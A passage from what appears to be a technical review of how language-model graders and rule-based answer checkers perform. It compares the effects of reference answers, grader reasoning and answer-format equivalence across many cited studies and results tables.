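Without the article, the grader flagged nearly every sentence, with or without the reference summary. With the article, it flagged far fewer correct sentences, and its balanced accuracy rose. Giving it the reference as well removed about three-quarters of that gain, although the reference was a good summary. Two repeats of each condition that included the reference gave almost the same results.

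On questions with a single correct answer, the reference improved grading instead. In the HaluEval experiment described earlier, which used 500 pairs of answers, it raised the same model's balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919, while a passage containing the relevant knowledge raised it only to 0.852. Adding the reference to the passage raised balanced accuracy by 0.051, whereas adding it to the article when grading summaries lowered it by 0.151.

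Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to what the reference leaves out. Suppose an article reports that a flood closed two bridges and forced 300 people from their homes. If the reference summary mentions only the 300 people and the response mentions only the bridges, a grader that looks for support in the reference will find none and may report an error, even though the response is accurate. By contrast, when a question has one correct answer, a response that gives a different answer is wrong.

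This doesn't explain why the grader relied on the reference when it also had the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest that comparing two short summaries is easier than finding the relevant passage in a long article, which may not contain one. They present this as an interpretation of their result, which is that the grader with both texts behaved more like the grader with only the reference than like the one with only the article. It flagged 70% of correct sentences, compared with 85% with only the reference and 31% with only the article.

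The evidence for the summaries comes from one grader and one test set, and the repeats used the same summaries. A small language model decided whether each reported error corresponded to a marked sentence, and no person checked its decisions. A stricter matching rule ranked the conditions with only the reference and with neither text in the same order. The researchers ran the grader three times and kept every error it reported in any run, which increases the number of correct sentences it flags in all four conditions.

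The researchers added the run on single-answer questions after their planned experiments, so it was exploratory. Since the correct answers there repeat the reference, the share of made-up answers that the grader caught is a fairer measure than balanced accuracy. The grader caught 88.2% with the reference and 85.0% with the passage. That difference accounts for only 1.6 of the 6.7 points by which the reference beat the passage in balanced accuracy. The two experiments also differ in task as well as in the number of acceptable answers. In one, the grader looks for errors in a summary, and in the other it judges a short answer.

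Other work suggests that a non-unique reference isn't always harmful. For *MORQA*, Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) collected medical questions with several answers written by professionals. Using more than one reference generally raised the correlation between model graders' scores and human ratings by 5 to 10 points, though not consistently on a set of questions about skin conditions. More references cover more of the acceptable answers, but agreement remained modest, and no grader's average correlation with the overall human ratings exceeded 0.43 on the three English question sets.

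In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), a single reference from a strong model raised the average accuracy of 11 open models in pairwise comparisons, whichever of several strong models had written it. Pairwise comparison may be more forgiving of a flawed reference than single grading is. If the reference leaves out a point that both responses make, both lose credit, but the better one can still win. In single grading, the same omission can lead the grader to reject a correct response.

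The labels in the summary experiment record whether a sentence agrees with the article, and a reference summary can't show that for facts it doesn't mention. The same reference might help a grader judge whether a summary covers the main points, but Kumar and colleagues didn't test this. Their results and those on faulty and incomplete keys suggest that a reference helps when a response that matches it is right and one that differs from it in meaning is wrong.

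## Experiments on how much the grader's own reasoning helps

Yan and colleagues and Krumdick and colleagues had graders write an analysis before each verdict, both with and without a reference answer. Their results therefore show how much a reference helps a grader that already reasons, but not how much the reasoning itself helps.

Studies of grader reasoning vary different things. Some turn the reasoning on or off. Some limit how many tokens the grader may write, which matters only if it would have written more. Others show the grader the reasoning that led to the response. This changes the grader's input without requiring it to write any reasoning of its own, so it can read thousands of tokens and still reply with one word.

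### What reasoning could change

In the error model described earlier, s is the chance that the grader compares the response with a right answer, and e is the rate of comparison errors. Without a reference, the grader has to find the answer itself, so reasoning can raise s. With a reference, s depends on the answer key, and reasoning mainly lowers e, because it can help the grader locate the final answer in a long response and convert one form of an answer into another. For example, a grader that must reply at once has to recognise that 2¹⁹ and 524,288 are the same number, while one that can write first can work out 2¹⁰ × 2⁹ = 1,024 × 512 = 524,288.

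The earlier invented values illustrate how much this might matter. Raising s from 0.7 to 0.9 increases the gap between the reference-free grader's acceptance rates for correct and wrong responses from 0.57 to 0.80. For the reference-guided grader, cutting comparison errors from 4% to 1% increases the gap only from 0.89 to 0.95. But if the answers are so hard to compare that this grader starts with 17% of comparisons wrong, cutting errors to 1% increases the gap from 0.64 to 0.95.

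Reasoning should therefore do little for easy comparisons, and it may do harm if the grader starts solving the question itself.

### Reasoning without a reference answer

The most detailed comparison of grading with and without reasoning, when no reference answer is given, concerns choices between two responses. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a reasoning phase. The models had to choose the better response in each pair from RewardBench, a test set with four categories, and saw every pair in both orders. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's results in the "reasoning" category. The last column compares the computation used with that of a plain verdict.

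| Method | Accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict | 77.06% | 1.00 |
| Plain verdict with seven worked examples | 79.15% | 8.74 |
| Several plain verdicts combined | 77.77% | 3.00 |
| Plain verdict with a reference answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.65% | 1.55 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 96.08% | 2.45 |

Combining several verdicts made without reasoning used more computation than reasoning did but gained less than a point, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement from reasoning. In this category, reasoning corrected a wrong verdict in 16.58% of cases and made a correct one wrong in 1.72%. In ordinary chat, where the model was already right about 95% of the time without reasoning, the figures were 2.66% and 1.82%.

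The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, also improved in the reasoning category, from 51.53% to 70.32%, but the reference didn't help it. On difficult chat questions, it stayed below 50% even with reasoning. On safety questions, the 4-billion-parameter model did better with a written list of criteria and no reasoning (95.34%) than with reasoning (87.70%). Jayarao and colleagues point out that safety grading depends on a specific policy, which the criteria spell out.

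These results don't show that reasoning generally helps more than a reference. The references came from another model, and the researchers don't report checking them. A reference may also be only one of several good answers. The researchers report no result for reasoning and a reference together, so it is unclear whether the reference would still have helped a model that reasons. The task was to compare two responses, so the results may not apply to grading single responses.

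*Multi-Crit* (2025), which also uses pairs, tests graders that read images as well as text. Reasoning clearly improved the 8-billion-parameter models, but it helped larger models little and sometimes amplified their biases. The gains were larger for questions with checkable answers than for open-ended tasks.

There is less evidence on single responses. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) compares two ways of training a model to imitate human ratings, including ratings of how engaging a short story is. One version learned from reasoning followed by a rating, and the other from ratings alone. The researchers conclude that the lack of reasoning made the second version a worse rater. Because the two versions had different training data, the comparison doesn't show how a trained grader's ratings would change if it stopped reasoning.

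### Reasoning with a reference answer

*Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), a technical report by ByteDance, shows that a reference-guided grader was much more accurate when it reasoned before judging. ByteDance built two model-based checkers that received the question, the reference and the response's answer. One replied "YES" or "NO", and the other wrote out its reasoning first. On 456 cases labelled by people, the plain checker was 82.7% accurate (about 79 errors) and the reasoning checker was 99.3% accurate (about 3 errors).

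The developers had chosen those 456 cases because the plain checker gave unstable verdicts on them. For example, it sometimes accepted the pair 2¹⁹ and 524,288 and sometimes rejected it. On the training examples, the plain checker was over 98% accurate and the reasoning checker over 99%, so the gain on ordinary cases is probably much smaller than 16.6 points. The reasoning checker also had its own training, alongside mathematics tasks, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

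*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) examines small models more broadly. In it, 13 models graded responses with a reference answer under two conditions: giving a one-word verdict in up to 10 tokens, or reasoning step by step in up to 8,192 tokens. Each condition covered 64,824 gradings of responses to mathematics, science and general questions.

On mathematics, the one-word verdict was more accurate for 8 of the 13 models, by 2 to 7 points on individual datasets for those that benefited. On general questions, reasoning was more accurate for 8 of the 13. The next table gives overall accuracy for seven of them:

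| Grader | 10 tokens | 8,192 tokens | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.15% | 65.53% | +22.38 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 67.92% | 76.37% | +8.45 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.56% | 87.81% | +0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.45% | 86.62% | +9.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.79% | 83.70% | −3.09 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.51% | 87.93% | −1.58 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.55% | 87.17% | −2.38 |

Laddha and colleagues attribute the losses in mathematics to overthinking, since matching a number or symbol is simple and further deliberation has little to improve. Across all subjects, reasoning lowered accuracy for all four models with at least 8 billion parameters and raised it for seven of the nine smaller ones.

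Some of the loss in mathematics may come from the instructions. The short prompt told graders to look only at the final answer. The references for mathematics included worked solutions, so a grader that reasoned through them might reject a correct answer because of a faulty step. The labels depended only on the final answer, so that rejection would count as an error.

The accuracy figures also don't show how strict the graders were. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two responding models were right 95.45% and 82.49% of the time, so a grader that accepted every answer would be about 89% accurate. A stricter grader could catch more wrong answers and still be less accurate, because it might also reject more of the correct ones, which are far more numerous.

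The largest single gain from reasoning was on WinoGrande, where the question is which of two people or things a sentence refers to. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 71.43% to 94.55%. Laddha and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of making such inferences in ten tokens, but the grader had the right answer and didn't need to make them. Reasoning may have helped it match the wording of the response to the reference, or kept it from relying on its own quick guess.

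*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) also suggests that the benefit depends on the grader. Two Gemini models marked computer science exams with a reference solution, a marking scheme and guidelines. For the weaker model, Gemini Flash-Lite, reasoning reduced the average difference from the human marks from 3.34 to 2.05 points over 570 exams. Without reasoning, it had marked 1.78 points too low on average, and reasoning nearly removed this bias. For Gemini 3 Flash, the difference rose from 1.23 to 1.39 points with reasoning on 100 exams. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so this is only weak evidence that reasoning hurt, but there is no sign that it helped.

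Both models did worse without the reference solution. Flash-Lite's average error rose to 4.13 points, and its marks were on average 3.30 points too high. Gemini 3 Flash's average error rose to 1.63 points. For Flash-Lite, the weaker model, adding reasoning therefore made more difference than removing the reference, although it still had the marking scheme, which presumably contained some of the same information.

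Models that reason with a reference can still mark inaccurately. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four models a reference solution and a marking scheme and had them reason before scoring 224 answers by school students. Even the best model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, was at least two points off on 26.3% of the answers. The experiment had no condition without reasoning, so reasoning may still have prevented worse errors.

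### How much reasoning a comparison needs

Zheng and colleagues, who trained SCI-Verifier to reason briefly, also compared general models with and without reasoning. Reasoning consistently made the models more accurate on VerifierBench and on the harder of Yan and colleagues' test sets. When Zheng's team trained checkers on the same data with and without reasoning, the version without it was faster but substantially less accurate.

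They also recorded how much each checker wrote. The table shows results on their own scientific test set, SCI-VerifyBench, where every checker had the reference answer:

| Checker | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B | 1 | 75.16% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 110 | 81.16% |
| GPT-5 | 385 | 84.92% |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | 491 | 86.28% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 685 | 78.16% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 1,715 | 76.96% |
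| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 4,601 | 75.64% |

Qwen3-235B wrote 4,601 tokens per verdict and was barely more accurate than xVerify, which wrote one. But xVerify was trained specifically for the task, unlike Qwen3-235B, so the comparison doesn't show that Qwen3-235B's reasoning was useless. SCI-Verifier had a further advantage because its training data came from the same process as the test. GPT-5's token count may also leave out reasoning that OpenAI doesn't show to users.

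The two Qwen3-30B models make a fairer comparison because they are the same size and neither was trained specifically as a checker. The "Instruct" model could write some reasoning in its reply, while the "Thinking" model is designed to produce a long chain of thought. On SCI-VerifyBench, the Thinking model wrote two and a half times as much and was 1.2 points less accurate. On VerifierBench, it was 1.6 points more accurate (90.42% against 88.78%), and on the harder set from Yan and colleagues the two were nearly equal.

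Differences of this size could easily come from the prompt. GPT-oss-20B's accuracy on SCI-VerifyBench rose from 70.32% to 78.08% with another prompt that also allowed reasoning. The safest conclusion is that a few hundred tokens can be enough for comparing scientific answers, and that several thousand bring no consistent improvement.

With suitable training, a checker may not need to write out its reasoning. On VerifierBench, CompassVerifier-32B was 89.88% accurate with one-token verdicts, while the Thinking model was 90.42% accurate and averaged 2,438 tokens. CompassVerifier's developers also made VerifierBench, but the results were similarly close on the harder set from Yan and colleagues, where CompassVerifier was 88.30% accurate and the Thinking model 88.60%.

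### Why a token limit is a weak test

Li and colleagues' VerifyBench looks like a direct test of length, because they ran every checker with limits of 8 and about 4,000 tokens. The benchmark has 3,989 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, taken from university courses and academic competitions. Each question has a reference answer and one response by the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The responses average 4,553 tokens and often contain corrections and abandoned attempts. Two annotators labelled each response, and another person reviewed the labels. A response that derived the right result but ended with a wrong answer counted as wrong.

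The researchers tested each of the two limits with two inputs, making four settings. The checker saw either the full response or only the final answer from the response's \boxed{} command, always with the question and the reference answer. The higher limit made almost no difference to the seven models that simply output a label. With the full response as input, each of these models' accuracy changed by less than half a point in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Some biology scores changed more, but the biology figures are less certain because the reported averages add up only if there were about 250 biology questions, instead of the stated 1,000 or so.

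All the checkers used xVerify's prompt, which Zheng and colleagues had to modify in their own tests to allow reasoning. A model that answers "correct" under a limit of 8 tokens will give the same answer under a limit of 4,000 if nothing prompts it to write more.

The models that reason by default gave no valid verdicts within 8 tokens, so their accuracy at that limit can't be compared with their accuracy at 4,000 tokens. With 4,000 tokens, their overall accuracy ranged from 77.07% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to 91.11% for Qwen3-14B. The best label-only checker, xVerify-9B-C, scored 90.86% in the same setting. Qwen3-14B did better than xVerify-9B-C in mathematics (85.39% against 82.78%) but worse in chemistry (92.61% against 96.18%).

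These differences can't show the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in size and training. Qwen3-32B, which is larger than Qwen3-14B and reasons in the same way, was only 84.69% accurate. A cleaner test would use the same model and prompt, and change only whether the model is told to reason first or answer immediately.

### Showing the grader the response's reasoning

Besides writing its own reasoning, a grader can read the reasoning behind the response. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested ten graders on answers to factual and mathematical questions, showing them either the answer alone or the answer with its reasoning. The graders had no reference answer and couldn't write any reasoning. They had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. Another model had labelled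 the answers by comparing them with reference answers.

On 500 questions from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, only 23.2% of Qwen3-8B's answers were correct. The researchers give error rates as shares of all answers. Converted to shares of the wrong and correct answers, they are:

| Grader | Wrong answers accepted: answer only | With reasoning | Correct answers rejected: answer only | With reasoning |
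|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

Qwen3-8B became far more lenient when it saw the reasoning behind an answer. In one example, the question asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video was, and the reference answer was Lisa Stelly. The reasoning placed the song on the wrong album, arrived at "Amanda Kessel" and seemed to confirm this with made-up details. Weak graders rejected the name alone but accepted it when they saw the reasoning.

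Claude became much stricter, and its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. Tu and colleagues take such gains as a sign that strong models can use the reasoning to find errors. But more than three-quarters of the answers were wrong, so a grader could raise its accuracy just by rejecting more answers. The gap between Claude's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers shrank from 0.62 to 0.48. GPT-4o's shrank slightly, and only DeepSeek's grew, from 0.46 to 0.52. The instruction to reply "uncertain" when in doubt may have made the strict graders look even stricter.

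The GSM8K results are misleading in the opposite direction. Reading the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6%, but only because the model then accepted 99% of the answers in a set where about 94% were correct. On a balanced set of 140 answers to harder mathematics questions, reading the reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 67.9% to 57.9% and GPT-4o's from 95.7% to 90.0%.

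Better-written reasoning misled the strong graders too. When DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the factual questions, reading its reasoning raised GPT-4o's false acceptance rate from about 17% to 87% and Claude's from about 12% to 63%.

To find out what influenced the graders, Tu and colleagues added four true but irrelevant sentences to the reasoning, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days, and left the answers unchanged. With the sentences at the beginning, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and Qwen3-8B's fell from 91.0% to 61.0%. Putting them at the end lowered the rates only to 39.2% and 86.0%. The graders were therefore judging how the reasoning read as well as whether the answer was right.

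A reference probably protects against this somewhat, because the grader can compare the response's last line with the reference. In Li and colleagues' tests with the 8-token limit, showing xVerify-9B-C the full response instead of only the boxed answer raised its accuracy from 89.07% to 90.96%. The full response can help when the boxed answer is incomplete or unclear. But xVerify was trained on full responses, and nobody seems to have repeated Tu and colleagues' experiment with a reference.

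### Reference and reasoning together

*Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tests the same grader with neither reasoning nor a reference, with each alone, and with both. This comparison can show whether reasoning and a reference can replace each other. The grader checks tool calls, in which a model fills in values for an external program, such as the date in a flight search, and decides whether a value is right. Another model call writes the reference, a text that derives the expected value from the conversation, without seeing the value under test.

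All four combinations gave the grader the full conversation, so the reference added no facts that the grader lacked. The best result was 96.01, with the reference and no grader reasoning. The researchers attribute the improvement to the reference, not to more reasoning by the grader. But the grader would otherwise have to do the work of deriving the reference, so their method partly moves the reasoning to an earlier step.

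The next table shows this result alongside four less complete comparisons. A dash marks a combination with no reported result. Higher is better except for the exam figures, which are average errors.

| Test and grader | Neither | Reference only | Reasoning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams, Gemini Flash-Lite (*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*) | 4.13 | 3.34 | – | 2.05 |
| Pairs of responses, Qwen3-4B (Jayarao and colleagues) | 77.06% | 85.65% | 96.08% | – |
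| VerifyBench, Qwen3-32B (Yan and colleagues) | – | – | 78.90% | 95.80% |
| Unstable cases, ByteDance's checkers (*Seed1.5-Thinking*) | – | 82.7% | – | 99.3% |
| Tool calls (*Judges Follow the Reference*) | below 96.01 | 96.01 | below 96.01 | below 96.01 |

Reasoning and a reference answer can each help a grader even when it already uses the other. The VerifyBench row shows this for references, and the exam and ByteDance rows show it for reasoning.

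No experiment seems to have tested all four combinations on single responses to mathematics or science questions, using reference answers that people have checked. It is therefore unclear how much reasoning still helps when a grader has a correct reference, and how much a reference still helps current models that reason well.

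## Human-labelled tests of equivalence checking across answer formats

Even with the right reference answer, a checker can reject a correct response because its answer is written in a different form. Huang and colleagues measured how often this happens with the fixed rules that many teams use in training. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets and collected 2,000 responses per dataset from four models, two that answer briefly and two that reason at length. GPT-4o then labelled all 8,000 responses by comparing them with the reference answers.

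To test these labels, two people marked 1,000 responses using the same instructions as GPT-4o. They marked 200 from each mathematics dataset and 200 from WebInstruct-Verified, which covers subjects such as physics and finance. Their kappa with GPT-4o was 0.93, which corresponds to disagreement on roughly 3% of responses.

The table shows the recall of three rule-based checkers, meaning the share of correct responses each accepted. All the responses came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, one of the two models that reason at length.

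| Checker | Math | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Almost every answer the rule-based checkers accepted was correct. Huang and colleagues report precision above 99% in mathematics, although Math-Verify's was 98.8% on Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four mathematics sets for all three checkers. The lowest recall in mathematics was 78%, from VERL, which mostly compares text and can't parse LaTeX. The 86% average recall that the paper highlights also matches VERL's average, while Math-Verify's average is 93%.

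One of the missed answers was to a question that asks how many times the diagonals of a convex polygon with n sides cross inside it, if no three diagonals meet at one point. The reference gives C_n^4, the number of ways to choose four corners out of n, and the response gives n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. The two are equal, but a program can confirm this only if it reads C_n^4 as a binomial coefficient rather than as a variable with a subscript and an exponent.

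Errors in GPT-4o's labels have little effect on the finding that the rules missed 12–22% of correct answers on Skywork-OR1. They matter more on Math, where the two better checkers missed only 5%, because GPT-4o may have wrongly labelled some of those missed answers as correct.

### Why recall falls for stronger models

Math-Verify's recall averaged 0.92 for the two DeepSeek models, lower than for the two weaker Qwen2.5 models. Huang and colleagues explain that only strong models can solve the more complex questions, whose answers the rules often misjudge.

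Recall counts only correct responses, so it depends on which questions a model gets right. Suppose a test has 50 questions with simple answers, where the rules accept 98% of correct responses, and 50 with complicated answers, where they accept 80%. If a weak model solves 45 of the first kind and 5 of the second, the rules accept 96% of its correct responses. If a strong model solves 48 of the first kind and 35 of the second, they accept 90%. Recall is lower for the strong model because complicated answers make up a larger share of its correct responses.

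This is probably not the whole explanation. The stronger models were also the ones that wrote long chains of reasoning, so part of the drop could come from how they present their answers, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

A small trained model can recover most of the correct answers that Math-Verify rejects. About 17% of the responses Math-Verify rejected were correct, judging by the precision of random guessing on them. General-Verifier, the 1.5-billion-parameter checker, accepted 86% of these correct responses on average, and 90% of the responses it accepted were correct. On Skywork-OR1, adding it to Math-Verify raised recall from 0.877 to 0.976 and lowered precision only from 0.988 to 0.980.

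### Accuracy by type of answer

In the main test set of Yan and colleagues, each of the four answer types has 250 correct and 250 wrong responses, so a program that rejected everything would score 50%. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Checker | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Text | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 85.60 | 75.60 | 55.00 | 51.60 | 66.95 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.80 | 77.80 | 88.40 | 78.00 | 83.25 |
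| CompassVerifier-32B | 94.20 | 89.80 | 96.80 | 89.40 | 92.55 |
| GPT-4o | 94.80 | 90.20 | 96.80 | 90.80 | 93.15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.60 | 94.00 | 99.00 | 92.60 | 95.80 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.00 | 94.80 | 99.20 | 91.40 | 95.85 |

Math-Verify's 51.60% on text answers is barely better than the score from rejecting every response. If it accepted no wrong responses, it accepted 3% of the correct text answers, 10% of the correct multiple-choice answers, 51% of the correct expressions and 71% of the correct numbers. The low figures for text and multiple-choice answers aren't surprising, because Math-Verify is a program for mathematical notation.

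The 71% for numbers is more surprising, because Math-Verify's recall in Huang and colleagues' tests was 88–95%. The mix of answers probably explains much of the difference. Yan and colleagues divided numbers into eight subtypes of nearly equal size, so angles, radicals and complex numbers each count about as much as whole numbers. In an ordinary mathematics dataset, plain numbers are far more common than these other types.

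The language models had the most trouble with expressions and text. GPT-4o was 98.00% accurate on sets but 78.12% on equations and 84.62% on formulas. On text, it was 93.31% accurate when the answer was a specific string and 85.26% when it had to judge whether two phrasings meant the same. Some of these groups are small. GPT-4o misjudged 14 of 64 equation responses and one of 50 set responses, so the true gap between equations and sets could be several points smaller or larger. Qwen3-32B was also less accurate on equations (87.50%) than on sets (98.00%).

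Yan and colleagues found that models often reject an unsimplified expression because it looks different from the reference, without simplifying it to check. This mistake is easy to make with equations, since y = 2x + 1 and 2x − y + 1 = 0 describe the same line but look quite different. Models also often made errors on answers with several values, rejecting some that listed the right values in a different order.

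### A test made of disputed cases

Yan and colleagues' second test set, VerifyBench-Hard, consists of responses that language models disagreed about. The researchers collected about 1.45 million responses from 18 open models and had five models judge them with the reference answer. They kept only cases where the five split three to two, sampled 2,000 of these across subjects and sources, and had people label them. After they removed unsuitable cases, 1,000 responses remained, of which 291 were correct.

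This selection largely fixes the scores of the five models used to make it. In every three-to-two split, either three or two of the five are right, so their average accuracy can't exceed 60% unless some change their verdicts when tested again. Their reported scores average 60.6%. Llama-3.3-70B was 54.70% accurate on this set and 83.25% on the main one, but the lower score is mainly a result of how the researchers built the set.

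To estimate everyday accuracy from a test like this, one has to know how common disputed cases are. If w is their share of all responses, the overall accuracy is

w × accuracy on disputed cases + (1 − w) × accuracy on the rest.

If 5% of responses are disputed, and a checker is 70% accurate on those and 99% accurate on the others, its overall accuracy is about 97.6%. Yan and colleagues don't report the share of responses that are disputed.

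Math-Verify was 76.00% accurate on the hard set, beating several large models, including GPT-4o (72.60%), Qwen3-235B (70.60%) and Qwen2.5-72B (62.40%). On numbers, it scored 84.52%, the highest of any checker. But rejecting every response in the hard set would have been 70.9% accurate. If Math-Verify accepted hardly any wrong responses, it accepted only about 18% of the correct ones. Its strictness helped its accuracy because most of the responses were wrong. It also had an advantage because the cases were selected using disagreements among language models, not rules.

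This advantage disappears when the models get better instructions. Zheng and colleagues tested several of them on the same set with a more detailed prompt, which explains when differently written answers count as equal and how to treat incomplete responses:

| Model | Yan and colleagues' prompt | Zheng and colleagues' prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.70% | 85.20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.40% | 85.20% |
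| Qwen3-235B | 70.60% | 86.80% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.40% | 83.40% |

With the second prompt, even the 4-billion-parameter model was more accurate than Math-Verify. Many of the cases were evidently hard because the original prompt left some points unclear.

### Rewritten answers in five fields

SCI-VerifyBench, the test set of Zheng and colleagues, has 500 responses each for mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general scientific questions. In each field, 350 are real responses by language models and 150 are rewrites of the reference answer.

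To produce the rewrites, the researchers chose 500 questions per field whose answers can take several forms. They prompted language models to rewrite each answer, with separate instructions for each kind of answer. For physics, they suggested changing units or using scientific notation, and for chemistry, they suggested using other names and codes for the same molecule.

A physics question asks how far apart two spectral lines appear after light passes through a crystal prism. The reference answer is 7.16 mm, and rewrites of it include 0.00716 m, 7,160 μm and 7.16 × 10⁻³ m. A checker only has to convert units to accept them.

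A chemistry question gives the systematic name of a molecule and asks for its SMILES string, which represents the molecule's atoms and bonds as a line of text. One rewrite of the reference answer is the systematic name itself. It identifies the right molecule but only repeats the question, so its correctness depends on whether the checker requires a SMILES string or just the right molecule. Another rewrite is a SMILES string with three nitrogen atoms, while the reference molecule has four. The researchers needed people to label the rewrites because they couldn't assume that every one was correct.

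Five models first judged the real and rewritten answers, and the researchers kept those on which the models disagreed most. At least two people with a degree then labelled each one. The final set includes only answers on which the people agreed, with a preference for those where they disagreed with the models. The accuracies, in per cent, are:

| Checker | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | General | All |
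|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 73.2 | 59.8 | 79.4 | 81.0 | 78.8 | 74.4 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 77.4 | 67.6 | 81.6 | 80.6 | 82.8 | 78.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.6 | 67.4 | 78.8 | 84.6 | 85.8 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.4 | 68.8 | 84.0 | 88.8 | 89.0 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5 | 82.6 | 74.6 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 90.4 | 84.9 |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | 87.6 | 79.6 | 80.6 | 94.4 | 89.2 | 86.3 |

Physics was the hardest field for all 18 checkers in the study. Zheng and colleagues attribute the low scores in physics and mathematics to transformations such as factorisations and Taylor expansions, whereas in the other fields a checker mostly needs to know the relevant facts. Rule-based checkers handle this variety poorly, and Zhao and colleagues list Math-Verify at 60.32% on this test.

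GPT-5 scored below 50% on rewritten answers in mathematics and physics. If this figure refers to the 150 rewrites per field, GPT-5 must have been right on at least 96% of the real responses in mathematics and 85% in physics to reach its overall scores. Most of its mistakes in mathematics would then come from the rewrites.

But the low score doesn't prove that GPT-5 can't recognise equivalent answers, because the researchers favoured cases where models and people disagreed, which lowers any model's score. Their prompts also presented some approximations as equivalent forms, such as replacing sin x with x − x³/6. If the human labellers accepted these, a checker that requires exact equality will lose marks for applying a stricter standard. SCI-Verifier could have learned the labellers' standards, because its training data came from the same process as the test.

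### When rules and a strong model disagree

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, tested rule-based checking on longer answers, namely equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices and piecewise functions. They needed a checker for a new benchmark and wanted to know whether to trust OpenAI's o3 or Math-Verify. Their test set, Principia VerifyBench, released in March 2026, contains only cases where the two disagreed.

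The researchers had two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, answer the benchmark's questions. They sampled 100 responses that Math-Verify had accepted and o3 had rejected, and 100 that Math-Verify had rejected and o3 had accepted. Two people judged each response and could answer "I don't know". The researchers kept the 168 responses on which both people gave the same verdict. Of these, o3 had graded 158 correctly (94.05%) and Math-Verify 10 (5.95%).

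Several of Math-Verify's false rejections came from trivial differences. It failed to match −4ni with −4in, where one version also set the imaginary unit i in upright type. It also rejected a response that gave the same infinite product as the reference but used a different letter for the index.

The reported precision and recall imply that the 168 cases include 93 that Math-Verify had accepted and o3 had rejected, and that 88 of those responses were wrong. Rule-based checkers can therefore accept wrong responses when the answers are complicated, despite their near-perfect precision in Huang and colleagues' tests. The hybrid design would accept all 88, because it never reviews what the rules accept. The paper's three examples of failures are all false rejections, so they don't explain why these 88 were accepted. The paper also doesn't report how often each kind of disagreement occurs, so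 we can't calculate a false acceptance rate from the 88 out of 93.

The researchers selected only responses on which o3 and Math-Verify disagreed, so one of the two was wrong every time. The result shows which to trust when they differ, as the researchers acknowledge, but not how accurate either is in general. The set also leaves out mistakes that both make. Other models also did well on the set. GPT-OSS-120B, which graded some of its own responses, was 95.24% accurate, and Qwen3-4B was 92.26% accurate, slightly ahead of CompassVerifier-32B at 91.66%.

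### Labels that need no people

A reference answer stays correct after a change that can't alter its meaning. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) used this idea to test rule-based checkers without human labels. It applied 43 changes, such as adding a space or a full stop, to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts. Some of the changes did alter the meaning, to test for false acceptances.

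| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | No verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Text-cleaning program from the DeepSeek-Math project | 95.2% | 0% |
| Program comparing text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 0% |

The second program accepted every equivalent answer it was able to judge, and all its failures came from errors in reading the input. The two settings of Math-Verify gave different verdicts on 49.9% of pairs, so a benchmark score that names only the library omits a setting that can change the verdict. The four percentages are less comparable than they look because the paper scores each checker only on the forms it is supposed to handle, even though it describes the inputs as identical.

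Spacing and punctuation account for 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's default setting. Xin concludes that the main problem is untidy text rather than difficult mathematics. That conclusion depends on the mix of changes in the test, because about half of the equivalent answers differed only in spacing or punctuation. Math-Verify rejected 37.2% of these, and it rejected rewritten sets about as often (37.5%). If rewritten sets had made up half of the test, they would have looked like the main problem.

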